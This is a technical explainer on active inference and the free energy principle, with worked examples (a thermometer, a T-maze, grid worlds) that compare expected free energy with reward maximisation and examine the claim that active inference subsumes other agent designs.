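# Active Inference as a Model of Agency: Free Energy, Preferences as Priors, and the Claim to Cover Other Agent Designs

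## Agents, generative models and variational free energy

Active inference is a mathematical account of how an agent perceives, learns and acts. The agent has a probabilistic model of how its sensations are caused. It revises its beliefs to fit what it senses, and acts to bring about the sensations the model predicts. Its goals are part of the model, in the form of a probability distribution that gives high probability to the outcomes the agent wants, whereas most theories of decision use a separate score for outcomes, such as a reward or a utility.

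The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed active inference from the mid-2000s on, at first as a theory of the brain. Researchers have since applied it to cells, robots and social groups, and many of its advocates hold that other accounts of agency, including reinforcement learning and control theory, are special cases of it. To judge that claim, a reader needs to understand a few quantities, none very hard, and keep track of terms that authors use in different ways.

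### Hidden states and generative models

An agent cannot observe the state of the world directly, so it must infer this hidden state from observations. For example, suppose a room is either warm or cold, and an agent's only information about the room comes from a thermometer that gives the right reading 90% of the time. Whether the room is warm or cold is the hidden state, s, and the thermometer reading is the observation, o.

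To get from o back to s the agent needs a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over hidden states and the observations they cause. It splits into two factors:

p(s,o) = p(o|s) p(s)

The prior, p(s), is the probability of each state before any observation. The likelihood, p(o|s), is the probability of each observation in each state. For the thermometer agent, let the prior be 0.5 each for warm and cold, and let the likelihood be 0.9 for a correct reading and 0.1 for a wrong one. The model is "generative" because it can produce simulated thermometer data, by drawing a state from the prior and then a reading from the likelihood for that state.

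An agent's generative model need not match the world. In the textbook *Active Inference*, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston (2022) distinguish the model from the "generative process", which is what actually produces the observations. The two may not even share variables. They allow that the world's hidden states might have five dimensions and the model's only two, and that a false model can be the better one if it explains the data more simply. "Optimal" inference in this literature therefore means optimal given the agent's model and computing resources, so even a badly deluded agent can be optimal. "Belief" means a probability distribution that the agent's internal variables encode, so saying that a bacterium has beliefs doesn't imply that it thinks.

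Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability of each state once the observation is in:

p(s|o) = p(o|s) p(s) / p(o)

The denominator p(o) is the total probability of the observation, summed over every state that could have caused it. Suppose the thermometer shows "cold". The cold room contributes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the warm room 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so p(o) = 0.5 and the posterior is 0.9 for cold and 0.1 for warm. The posterior matches the thermometer's reliability because the prior was even.

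In the textbook's example of a lopsided prior, a person is 90% sure that an object is an apple and thinks there is a 10% chance it is a frog. Apples jump with probability 0.01 and frogs with probability 0.81. When the object jumps, the joint probability of a frog and a jump is 0.081, and that of an apple and a jump is 0.009, so this one observation raises her belief that it is a frog to 90%.

### Surprise and KL divergence

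Surprise is the negative log probability of an observation under the generative model, −log p(o). This report uses natural logarithms throughout, so the unit is the nat. The jump had probability 0.09, so its surprise was about 2.4 nats. Under a rival model in which the thing is always a frog, its surprise would have been only about 0.2 nats. Surprise can therefore be used to compare models as well as observations. Statisticians call p(o) the evidence for the model, so lowering surprise means raising the evidence.

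Surprise in this sense doesn't depend on feelings, so an agent without them has just as much of it. It also differs from "Bayesian surprise", which is the amount by which an observation changes the belief. If someone were completely certain that it was an apple and then saw it jump, the surprise would be 4.6 nats but the Bayesian surprise would be exactly zero, because no evidence can shift a prior of one.

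In active inference, surprise can also measure how far an agent is from where it wants to be. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston treat a fish out of water as being in a surprising state, because the model that goes with being a fish assigns high probability to being in water. Surprise measures this distance only if someone has given the model a preference prior, a distribution that favours the states or observations the agent wants.

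The other basic tool is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D[q‖p] = E_q[log q(s) − log p(s)]

E_q is the average over states, weighted by their probabilities under q. The divergence is never negative, is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and is infinite if a state has zero probability under p but not under q. Its value depends on the order of the distributions, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. For example, it is 0.511 nats when q is (0.5, 0.5) and p is (0.1, 0.9), and 0.368 nats when they are swapped.

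### The frameworks it competes with

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Each outcome o has a utility u(o), each option a leads to outcomes with probabilities p(o|a), and the agent chooses the option with the largest sum of p(o|a) u(o). Suppose a warm room has utility 10 and a cold one 0, and running the heater lowers utility by 3. The room will be warm with probability 0.9 if the heater is on and 0.5 if it is off. Heating then has expected utility 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 and not heating has 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the agent heats. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences over gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, with the utilities fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. The theory keeps probabilities and utilities separate, so a stronger preference for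 warm rooms does not change how likely they are.

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the agent receives a numerical reward after each action and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. It learns a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions. Many methods also learn a value function, V(s) = E[Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t)], the total reward that the agent can expect from state s onwards. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. In the Bellman equation, the value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state. The designer writes the reward R, but the agent actually pursues V, as *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) points out.

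A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the usual way to describe a task in which the agent cannot see the state. It consists of states, actions, observations, a reward function, the probability that each action turns one state into another, and the probability of each observation in each state. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent keeps a probability distribution over states, updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation, and uses it to choose actions.

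Active inference models of discrete choices have nearly the same structure as POMDPs. *Active Inference* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2017), a journal article that shares its title with the textbook, specifies one table of observation probabilities, one table of transitions for each action, and a prior over the starting state. A prior over outcomes replaces the reward function, and the article equates the logarithm of that prior with utility. If a POMDP solver and an active inference agent share these tables but behave differently, the difference must come from what they optimise or how well they approximate it.

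"Policy" means different things in reinforcement learning and active inference. Friston and colleagues define a policy as a sequence of actions indexed by time, such as "heat for two hours, then stop." They contrast this with the usual definition in reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns an action to each state, for example "whenever it is cold, heat." An active inference agent also infers its own policy as it would any other hidden variable, treating several policies as competing hypotheses about what it will do.

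### Variational free energy

Bayes' rule was easy to compute for a room with two states, but it quickly becomes impractical for larger models. De Vries gives the example of a small model with 80 parameters that can each take ten values, where the sum in the denominator has 10^80 terms. An agent with finite computing power needs a way to avoid computing that sum.

Variational inference replaces the sum with a search. The agent picks a distribution q(s) of some manageable form as its provisional belief, scores it, and adjusts it to improve the score. The score is the variational free energy (VFE):

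F[q] = E_q[log q(s) − log p(s,o)]

The square brackets mean that F depends on the whole distribution q. The agent has everything it needs to compute F, since q is its own belief, p(s,o) is its own model, and it has already observed o.

To see what F measures, use the product rule to write p(s,o) as p(s|o) p(o). The term log p(o) does not involve s, so it comes out of the average:

F[q] = E_q[log q(s) − log p(s|o)] − log p(o)

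The average on the right is the KL divergence from q to the true posterior, and −log p(o) is the surprise. Hence

F[q] = D[q(s)‖p(s|o)] + surprise

A KL divergence cannot be negative, so VFE (F) is an upper bound on surprise, and the two are equal only when q equals the true posterior. In a large model the agent can compute neither the divergence nor the surprise, but it can compute (or at least estimate) their sum, which is F. The surprise does not change while the agent adjusts q, so any decrease in F is an equal decrease in the divergence. This brings q closer to the true posterior without the agent having to calculate that posterior. Machine learning researchers maximise the negative of F, which they call the evidence lower bound.

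The search for q usually stops short of the exact posterior. If the designer allows only bell-shaped distributions and the posterior has two peaks, a gap remains even at the best available q. De Vries calls this gap a "solution cost" and argues that a poorer model with efficient inference can have a lower F than a better model with inefficient inference. That ranking follows from the formula, but the gap measures how far q is from the posterior. It doesn't measure the operations, time or power used to compute q, so it doesn't support de Vries's reading of it as the computational resources that inference requires.

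Factoring the model the other way, as p(o|s) p(s), gives a second form:

F[q] = D[q(s)‖p(s)] − E_q[log p(o|s)]

The divergence is now between the belief and the prior. It is called complexity, or Bayesian surprise, and it measures how far the agent has changed its mind. The other term, accuracy, is the average log probability of the observation under the belief. An agent that minimises F changes its mind only as far as the improvement in fit justifies, which is a version of Occam's razor.

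VFE can also be written in a third way, as the average of −log p(s,o) minus the entropy of q, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. This form explains the name, because physicists write the free energy of a gas as energy minus an entropy term. VFE has the same mathematical form but is not measured in joules. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston warn that an agent minimising VFE is changing its beliefs, and that VFE does not describe the particles of its body.

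### The thermometer, worked through

Back to the room. The prior is even, the thermometer is right nine times in ten, and it shows "cold". The surprise is −log 0.5 = 0.693 nats. Suppose the agent has not yet reacted, so that q is still (0.5 warm, 0.5 cold). The joint probabilities with a cold reading are 0.05 for warm and 0.45 for cold, and so

F = 0.5 log(0.5/0.05) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.45) = 1.151 + 0.053 = 1.204

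Here is what happens as the belief shifts towards cold, in nats and with rounding:

| Belief (warm, cold) | Complexity | Accuracy | F | Gap above surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −1.204 | 1.204 | 0.511 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | 0.082 | −0.765 | 0.847 | 0.154 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.368 | −0.325 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.693 | −0.105 | 0.799 | 0.105 |

F is lowest at (0.1, 0.9), the posterior that Bayes' rule gave directly, where it equals the surprise. The belief in the bottom row, which rules out a warm room, fits the reading better than any other in the table. Its F is still higher than the posterior's, because a reading from a thermometer that errs one time in ten does not justify that certainty.

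### Changing the belief, or changing the reading

F depends on two things the agent can influence, its belief q and the observation o. *A free energy principle for the brain* (Friston, Kilner and Harrison, 2006) bases its account on both. A system can change the distribution it encodes (perception) or how it samples its surroundings (action).

Suppose the thermometer agent holds a belief of 0.9 warm when a cold reading comes in. F is then 2.451 nats. The agent can lower F to 0.693 by revising its belief to 0.1 warm and 0.9 cold. It can also keep its belief and switch on the heater, which lowers F to the same value once the thermometer shows "warm". Both readings are equally surprising under an even prior, so F doesn't favour a warm room, and the agent has no reason to heat the room rather than revise its belief.

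The two readings are no longer equally surprising if the prior favors a warm room. With a prior of 0.9 for warm and the same thermometer, a cold reading has probability 0.18 and a surprise of 1.715 nats, while a warm reading has probability 0.82 and a surprise of 0.198 nats. After a cold reading, the posterior is fifty-fifty, and revising the belief to match it lowers F to 1.715 nats but no further. The agent can remove the remaining difference of about 1.5 nats by heating the room until the thermometer reads warm.

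The 0.9 would be a forecast if it came from long records of the room, but in the example it functions as a goal because it leads the agent to the heater switch. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston accept this and describe such an agent as having an "optimism bias". In their example, a person whose model puts body temperature in a narrow range feels too hot, and does better to open a window than to conclude that being hot is fine. The three suggest that agents revise beliefs they hold with little confidence and act on those they hold firmly.

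An agent that minimises F tracks the world only as well as its model allows. For example, the agent could also warm the thermometer in its hand. Under the model above, F would fall exactly as far as if the room had warmed up, because F depends on the reading and the model's only cause of warm readings, apart from random error, is a warm room. A model that included the effect of hands on the thermometer would remove this problem.

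### Why variational free energy cannot rank plans

The agent cannot use variational free energy (VFE) to choose between heating the room for the next two hours and waiting for the sun. The formula requires an observation o, and the readings that would distinguish the two plans do not exist yet. At the moment of choosing, the past readings and the belief about the room's current state are the same under both plans, so F is the same too.

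Parr, Pezzulo and Friston call VFE retrospective because it is a function of past and present observations. Friston and colleagues likewise argue that beliefs about what to do have to rest on future outcomes, because the agent's actions determine those outcomes. The agent must therefore run its model forward under each policy and score the states and observations it predicts. Active inference uses expected free energy as that score. VFE alone is enough for an agent that only reacts, like a reflex or a thermostat, but an agent that plans also needs expected free energy.

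### The principle, the architecture and the theory

F is older than the theory. Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025), in *Five Fristonian Formulae*, a tribute for Friston's 65th birthday, place its first use in his brain imaging work, where it was used to compare statistical models of scan data. The proposal that the brain itself minimises F came later, and Ramstead (2024), in *The Free Energy Principle*, dates it to 2005. The 2006 paper with Kilner and Harrison presented perception and action as two ways to lower F, and by 2010 Friston was offering the scheme as a way to unify existing theories of the brain. In Ramstead's summary of the 2010 version, perception and learning make the agent more like the world, and action makes the world more like the agent. Over the 2010s Friston and others extended the principle from brains to physical things in general. The 2017 article worked out planning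 agents and the neural activity that might implement them, and the textbook followed in 2022.

Along the way two names came to stand for at least three ideas.

The free energy principle, the most general of them, is the claim that any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings can be described as minimising VFE. Ramstead says explicitly that "any system" includes rocks, trees and societies, and that such things look to an outside observer *as if* they minimise VFE. He also holds that the principle is a piece of mathematics, which experiments can no more refute than they can refute calculus. Experiments can test the particular models built with it.

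Active inference builds on the free energy principle and treats both perception and action as inference. Someone can accept either the principle or active inference without the other. An engineer can program an agent to minimise F and think the claim about rocks is irrelevant, and a physicist can accept the principle's mathematics but doubt that any neuron computes a free energy. Even de Vries, a supporter, notes that the physics determines only how a system's internal states move, and that reading those states as beliefs about the outside world is an interpretation the dynamics don't require.

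"Active inference" can mean an architecture that a programmer can build from a generative model, a routine that minimises VFE, a preference prior and a procedure for choosing policies. It can also mean a theory of what agents are, which holds that an organism's continued existence consists in minimising surprise.

The textbook has a chapter on each of two routes into the subject, each closer to one of these two meanings. The "low road" starts from Hermann von Helmholtz's nineteenth-century idea of perception as unconscious inference, moves to the modern hypothesis that the brain does Bayesian statistics, extends this approach to action and planning, and ends with a mechanism. The "high road" starts from survival. An organism has to stay within a limited range of states (a fish in water, a human body near 37°C), and leaving that range counts as surprising. Surprise is hard to compute, but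 the organism can compute VFE, which is a bound on it. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston use the low road to show how agents minimise free energy and the high road to say why they must, and regard the two as complementary.

The roads match the meanings only loosely, though, since the low road can evidently also lead to a claim about everything. De Vries classes as low road a 2025 derivation by Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead that reaches the general principle from information theory, without the usual physical assumptions.

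The architecture and the theory need different evidence. If a warehouse robot that ran on active inference outperformed its rivals, that would support the architecture but wouldn't show whether bacteria infer anything. De Vries's paper argues for the architecture but presents no benchmark comparisons with existing methods. Conversely, if the principle is true of everything that persists, it is already true of a robot that runs on reinforcement learning, so its truth is no reason to rebuild that robot around active inference.

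### Three meanings of "subsumes"

In the preface to the textbook, Friston writes that active inference is not intended to replace reinforcement learning or decision theory and will, he hopes, bring them into a unified framework. The wording is stronger in the chapter on the low road, which states that active inference "subsumes" several decision schemes. "Subsumes" could mean any of three things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

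The weakest kind of equivalence is behavioural, meaning that two agents act alike in the situations considered, whatever goes on inside them. A thermostat that switches at 19 degrees and an agent with a full generative model of the house might turn the heating on at the same moments all winter. They may still act differently in situations that were not considered. If someone puts an ice cube next to the sensor, the thermostat turns the heating on, but an agent that models sensor faults may leave it off.

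Objective recovery means that the formula for one agent's objective reduces to another's under stated assumptions or in a limit. In the textbook, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston give examples by deleting terms from the expected free energy. Removing the preferences leaves a drive to gain information, and removing the term for ambiguity (uncertainty about observations even when the state is known) leaves a form of risk-sensitive control. These results are exact, but they apply to a given agent and task only if the assumptions hold. Even then, two programs with the same objective can act quite differently if one of them searches badly.

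Architectural equivalence is the strictest kind, since it requires the two agents to have corresponding parts that learn and interact in the same way. For example, a reinforcement learner that has built a table of values by trial and error may pursue the same objective as an agent that plans with a model of the world and, after enough practice, make the same moves. But the two are not architecturally equivalent, because the planner has a model instead of a table. Their behavior differs when the goal moves. The planner can work out a new route as soon as it knows the goal's new location, while the learner has to unlearn its old values step by step.

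Advocates of active inference have a stake in showing that its architecture differs from that of other agent designs. De Vries contrasts a conventional robot, which combines a neural network for vision, a planner, a feedback controller and a separate learning algorithm, with a design in which one kind of computation does all of these jobs. If the contrast is as sharp as he draws it, active inference cannot also contain the conventional robot's architecture, though it might still recover that robot's objective or reproduce its behaviour.

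## Expected free energy and the choice of actions

Variational free energy (VFE) cannot be used to rank policies, which here are fixed sequences of actions. An active inference agent instead ranks them by their expected free energy (EFE), written G, with lower values being better.

G(π) = E[log q(s|π) − log p̃(s,o)]

Here q is the prediction model, the agent's predicted distribution over states and observations under policy π, and p̃ is the preference prior. The free energy is called "expected" because it is averaged over predicted states and observations.

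### Two forms of the score

Both of the common ways to write G appear in the work of Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*. In one, the designer states preferences over hidden states and leaves the likelihood p(o|s) as it is. G then splits into

G(π) = D[q(s|π)‖p̃(s)] + E[H[p(o|s)]]

The KL divergence is the risk, which measures how far the predicted states are from the preferred ones. The other term is the ambiguity, the average entropy H of observations given the state, which is lower when each state produces its observation more reliably. The ambiguity is 0.325 nats for a thermometer that is right nine times in ten, 0.693 for one that shows "warm" or "cold" at random, and zero for a perfect one. Da Costa and colleagues compare the effect of this term to a drunk's search for lost keys under the streetlight, where he can at least see.

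In the other form, the designer states preferences over observations:

G(π) = −E[log p̃(o)] − E[D[q(s|o,π)‖q(s|π)]]

If we treat log p̃(o) as the utility of an observation, the first term is the negative expected utility. The second term subtracts the information gain, which is how much the agent expects the observation to change its beliefs about the state. Expecting to learn more therefore lowers G.

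Low ambiguity does not guarantee high information gain. Information gain is the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity, so it also depends on what the agent already knows. Someone who is already certain of a room's temperature learns nothing about it from a perfect thermometer, even though the readings have zero ambiguity.

Both forms can be calculated for the room example. The room will be warm with probability 0.9 if the agent heats it and 0.5 if the agent waits. The agent's preferences assign probability 0.9 to a warm room, which, given the thermometer's accuracy, implies a preferred probability of 0.82 for a "warm" reading.

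| In nats | Heat | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over states | 0 | 0.511 |
| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| G, state form | 0.325 | 0.836 |
| Negative expected log preference | 0.471 | 0.957 |
| Information gain | 0.146 | 0.368 |
| G, observation form | 0.325 | 0.589 |

Both forms favour heating, but the margin is 0.511 nats in the state form and only 0.263 in the observation form. The two forms are interchangeable only under a constraint that links preferences over states to preferences over observations. Waiting brings the larger information gain because it leaves the temperature to chance, so the reading resolves more uncertainty. The agent gets credit for this gain even though its own inaction created the uncertainty.

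### From scores to actions

The agent turns scores into probabilities with a softmax function:

q(π) ∝ p(π) exp(−G(π))

p(π) is a prior over policies, such as a habit. If the prior is even, a policy that scores one nat better is e, or about 2.7, times as probable. In the room, the state form gives heating a probability of 62.5% and the observation form gives it 57%. To get the probability of the next action, Da Costa and colleagues add up the probabilities of all policies that begin with it. Their agent takes the most probable action, although they recommend sampling when the aim is to model the behaviour of people or animals.

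A fixed sequence of actions cannot respond to what happens along the way. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) gives the example of a good first move that leads at random to one of two places, each of which requires a different second move. Every fixed sequence that starts with this move fails about half the time, so the move looks worse than it is.

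They tested this in a small maze with random transitions, where a cue reveals which goal gives a reward of 1 and which gives −1, and a safe exit gives 0.33. A standard EFE planner, which scores fixed sequences of actions, visited the cue in 66% of 200 episodes and reached the right goal in 61%. Sophisticated inference, a version that searches a tree of its own future beliefs and reactions, reached the right goal in 94%. Both planners use EFE, so the gap comes from the second planner's ability to anticipate its own reactions. This ability also matters for the best-known argument that EFE agents are more curious than reward maximisers.

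### Three agents in a T-maze

The T-maze is a standard test of information seeking. In the version that Da Costa and colleagues use, an agent starts in the middle and has two moves, each of which can take it to the middle, either of two upper arms or a bottom arm. One upper arm pays $1,000 for every step spent there and the other costs $1,000 a step. The agent doesn't know which upper arm pays, but a coloured cue in the bottom arm reveals it.

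They describe three agents. The active inference agent visits the cue, then goes to the rewarding arm, and always ends with $1,000. For the reward maximiser, every first move has an expected reward of zero, so it picks one at random. Three-quarters of the time it leaves the middle, learns where the reward is, and ends with $2,000, $1,000 or nothing, with equal probability. Otherwise it stays in the middle and still doesn't know where the reward is when it makes its second move. The third agent maximises reward plus information gain. It always leaves the middle, but chooses at random between the cue and the two upper arms.

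Da Costa and colleagues conclude that minimizing EFE makes an agent sensitive to information and averse to risk. They also conclude that maximizing expected reward does neither, and that adding information gain to reward makes the agent sensitive to information but not averse to risk.

They also concede that small changes to the reward remove the difference. If staying in the middle costs $1, the reward maximiser leaves it. If the bad arm costs $1,001 instead of $1,000, the reward maximiser goes to the cue first, as the active inference agent does. They object that nobody can say whether the right figure is $1,001 or $1,005, and that tuning rewards by hand becomes impractical in complex environments. They would rather keep the true reward and build caution and curiosity into the objective.

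### The T-maze recalculated

The reward maximiser in this comparison looks only one move ahead. A POMDP solver, the usual reward maximiser for tasks with hidden states, plans over both moves and takes into account what it will learn from the first. If it visits the cue first, it earns nothing on that move and $1,000 on the second. If it tries an upper arm first, it gains or loses $1,000 with equal probability, but either way it learns where the reward is and collects $1,000 on the second move. The total is $2,000 or nothing, which averages $1,000. If it stays in the middle, it learns nothing, and its second move has an expected reward of zero.

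So an ordinary reward maximiser values the cue at $1,000 more than waiting, even without a bonus for curiosity, because it can use the information to choose its next action.

The active inference agent's log preferences in the maze are 1,000 for the rewarding arm, −1,000 for the punishing arm and zero elsewhere, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. (Da Costa and colleagues mistakenly reverse these signs in the caption that defines the task, which gives the rewarding arm the lowest probability. The first-move calculation below gives the same result either way.) A state consists of a location and the side on which the reward lies, and it fully determines the observation.

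Under Da Costa and colleagues' own definition, ambiguity is therefore zero everywhere. This includes the middle, since an agent there always observes that it is in the middle. They say that the arms and the cue have lower ambiguity than the middle because those locations reveal where the reward is, but that describes information gain.

Risk is also the same for every first move. After any first move, the agent knows its location and considers the two possible reward sides equally likely, so the predicted distribution has entropy log 2. The expected log preference is the same too, because the 1,000 and the −1,000 cancel in an upper arm. The sum of risk over states and ambiguity is therefore exactly equal for the middle, the cue and the arms.

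The observation form does separate them. The cue and the arms each bring an information gain of log 2, or 0.69 nats, and the middle brings none. This table gives the value of each first move relative to staying in the middle, with the sign of G reversed so that higher is better:

| First move | Reward, one move ahead | Reward, two moves ahead | State form of EFE | Observation form of EFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
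| Middle | $0 | $0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cue | $0 | $1,000 | 0 | 0.69 nats |
| Upper arm | $0 | $1,000 | 0 | 0.69 nats |

Even the 0.69 depends on the designer's choice to make seeing the middle exactly as desirable as seeing each of the two cue colours. If the designer instead derives the preferences over observations from the preferences over states, "middle" gets the combined probability of two states while each colour gets the probability of one, and the advantage disappears.

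The cue doesn't score better than the upper arm in any of these columns. Scoring whole two-move sequences with the state form doesn't help, since all sixteen tie. If the active inference agent can plan to react to what it observes, as in sophisticated inference, the cue and the arm both score about 1,000 nats better than the middle, but they still tie with each other.

Da Costa and colleagues attribute risk aversion to the KL divergence, which grows large when a policy gives probability to outcomes that the preference prior makes very improbable. Here, however, an equally large credit for the preferred outcome cancels that penalty. For the cue to score better than the arm, the log preferences have to be asymmetric, for example with −1,001 for the punishing arm. The arm then scores half a nat worse than the cue. In the state form, the middle still ties with the cue until the designer lowers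 the middle's log preference too. The reward maximiser required the same two adjustments, and choosing between magnitudes of 1,001 and 1,005 is as hard for a log preference as for a reward.

### What built-in curiosity buys

EFE in its observation form differs from expected reward, but the difference is narrower than the T-maze comparison suggests. If the maze ended after one move, the cue would be useless, and a reward maximiser would be indifferent between the cue and the middle. The active inference agent would still prefer the cue by log 2, because it values even information that it will never use.

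An agent may benefit from collecting knowledge even when it can't foresee a use for it. But Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, ran an experiment in which doing so hurt performance. In each trial, an agent could explore a gate with an unknown destination or visit a cue that revealed which of two goals held the reward, but not both. An EFE planner that also valued learning about the gate kept exploring it until trial 15, and chose the right goal in 95.5% of 200 trials. An agent that knew the gate's destination from the start visited the cue every time and always chose the right goal.

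EFE also gives information and preference equal weight, so one nat of information makes up for one nat of log preference. If an agent's log preference rises by one per dollar, it would give up at most 69 cents of expected reward for the information in the cue, unless it also plans to act on what it learns. If its log preference rises by one per thousand dollars, it would give up as much as $693 for the same information. The balance between exploring and exploiting, which advocates present as a strength of EFE, therefore depends on how steeply the designer makes log preference rise with reward.

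In Kouw's grid-world experiment, the preference prior determined whether the planner sought information. A cue at the end of a dead-end corridor revealed which of two goals held the reward. The prior put 0.998 on a reward, 0.001 on a loss and 0.001 on neither. Under this prior, choosing a goal without seeing the cue scores about 3.5 nats better than another step without a reward, while the cue provides at most 0.69 nats of information. The standard EFE planner never visited the cue and reached the rewarding goal in 45% of 200 trials. When Kouw changed the preferences so that a loss was worse than waiting, the same planner visited the cue every time and reached the rewarding goal in all but one trial.

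Kouw concludes that standard EFE gets its exploration from the design of the preferences. He instead requires a minimum amount of information and solves for the weight on information gain that meets it. A weight of one gives standard EFE, while setting it to zero removes the agent's curiosity. With the minimum he set, the agent visited the cue on every trial and reached the rewarding goal in 84% of them, which is much better than 45% but worse than EFE with the loss-averse preferences.

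### Is it the free energy of the future?

Advocates usually justify EFE by starting from the claim that an agent exists by minimising free energy. The agent also has beliefs about which policies it will follow, and they argue that its only consistent belief is that it will follow policies that minimise free energy in the future. Since future observations are unknown, they conclude that the agent has to minimise the expected value, and therefore minimises EFE.

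Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accept the argument up to the last step. They point out that VFE compares the model with the belief that the agent holds *after* an observation. To extend VFE to the future, the agent should average over the observations it might make and use the belief it would hold after each one. They call the result the free energy of the future (FEF):

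FEF(π) = E[log q(s|o) − log p̃(s,o)]

G(π) = E[log q(s|π) − log p̃(s,o)]

The two formulas differ in one term. FEF contains the belief after the observation and G contains the prediction before it. Subtracting one from the other gives

FEF(π) − G(π) = E[log q(s|o) − log q(s|π)] = information gain

Expected free energy (EFE) is the free energy of the future (FEF) minus the information gain. FEF inherits the complexity term of ordinary variational free energy, which penalises changes of belief. When Millidge and colleagues split FEF into accuracy and complexity, the information gain appears with a plus sign, so an agent that minimises FEF tries to get what it wants while learning as little as possible.

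Whether FEF discourages gathering information depends on how the preference model is factorised, and the usual splits of FEF and EFE use different factorisations. If FEF uses the one from the observation form of EFE, its belief terms cancel and only the expected surprise −E[log p̃(o)] remains, so the agent is indifferent to information but doesn't avoid it. FEF doesn't reward information under either factorisation, although advocates said that minimising free energy over time would produce such a reward.

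EFE also lacks the property that justified VFE, which is being an upper bound on surprise. FEF keeps this property, but EFE normally lies below the expected surprise by the amount of the information gain. In the room, waiting has an expected surprise of 0.957 nats but a G of 0.589. An agent can therefore lower G by learning more, without making its observations any less surprising.

Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future (FEEF), which is the KL divergence between everything the agent predicts and everything it prefers:

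FEEF(π) = D[q(s,o|π)‖p̃(s,o)]

Unlike EFE, FEEF reduces to VFE once an observation has arrived, which is attractive because one objective can then serve for both perception and planning. FEEF also contains the same information gain as EFE, so they infer that agents with either objective will explore in the same way.

That inference doesn't hold. FEEF equals EFE minus the ambiguity, so it also contains a reward for noisy observations, and the two effects cancel. With exact inference and preferences over observations, FEEF is the divergence between predicted and preferred observations. If the T-maze also had a lamp that lit up blue or green at random, the agent would predict even odds for the colour of both the lamp and the cue. If it liked the colours equally, FEEF would give the lamp and the cue the same score, while EFE would favour the cue by log 2. Kouw runs into the same problem when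 he restores the KL form to EFE, because the ambiguity term cancels and only risk remains.

### Adding curiosity to the model

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries instead keep VFE as the objective and change the generative model. Their work refines a 2025 preprint led by de Vries. They start with a model of the future that already includes a preference prior and multiply it by three factors called epistemic priors. The first favours plans that leave many future states open. The second favours states that produce clear observations. The third favours observations that give the agent information about unknown parameters of its world, such as where a key is hidden. The expected information gain about parameters is called novelty.

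Each factor is the exponential of an entropy or a KL divergence. VFE contains the negative logarithm of the model, so each factor turns into an added term, and the sum works out as

F = E[G(π)] + complexity + constant

The complexity term penalises beliefs that depart from the model's predictions. The identity is exact, and it makes planning a case of VFE minimisation, as perception and learning are.

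But the epistemic priors are unusual because they depend on q, the belief the agent is optimising, whereas an ordinary prior is fixed before inference begins. They also have exactly the form needed to obtain EFE. Nuijten and colleagues compared agents that minimised VFE with and without these priors over 200 episodes of a T-maze. With the priors, the agent always visited the cue and always found the reward. Without them, it never visited the cue and found the reward in 48% of episodes, which is chance level. Both agents minimised VFE, so the curiosity came from the priors.

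The follow-up by Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, makes the additions easier to see. They rewrite the epistemic priors as entropy corrections, terms added to the VFE of the model with preferences. For each time step, with θ for the unknown parameters and a for the action, the corrections are

2H[o|s,θ] − H[o|s] − H[s_t|s_{t−1},a_t]

One copy of H[o|s,θ] is the ambiguity. The other copy minus H[o|s] is the negative of the novelty. The last term rewards keeping future states open, and combines with the preferences to give the risk.

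They also show that this is not enough for planning. VFE depends on the agent's whole belief about the future, including things it doesn't control. Suppose an agent wants to cross some ice. If it gets across, it probably didn't slip, so ordinary inference with the goal built in makes the agent too optimistic that it won't slip. The agent may then choose a route that works only with luck.

The remedy is a separate planning correction, which Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues introduced in 2024. It adds H[a_t|s_{t−1}], the uncertainty about the action in each state. Ordinary VFE rewards an agent for keeping its actions random, and the correction cancels that reward. The optimisation then yields a policy in the reinforcement learning sense, a rule from states to actions, that can achieve its predicted score. An agent with this correction alone maximises expected reward; the correction does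 not make it curious.

The recipe is still changing. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025) gives a version with one copy of H[o|s,θ] and no −H[o|s], so it lacks the novelty term. It also lists planning as a different type of inference. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the epistemic priors to more kinds of parameters but still needs the planning correction added separately.

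### Three grid worlds

Nuijten and colleagues tested the corrections in three grid worlds, with 1,000 episodes for each method. In Frozen Lake the agent crosses a grid with hidden holes, and a scan action makes all its later observations nearly exact. In RockSample it can collect rocks, check whether they are good or bad, or leave for a fixed reward of 1. Each check gives a single noisy reading. In Wumpus World it looks for gold among pits and a monster, and a scan sharpens its readings for one step only.

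| Added to VFE | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, mean reward | RockSample, good rocks collected | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.9% | 1.00 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 0% | 5.5% |
| Planning correction and future-state term | 50.0% | 1.00 | 0% | 24.0% |
| Planning correction and older epistemic method without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 0% | 5.0% |
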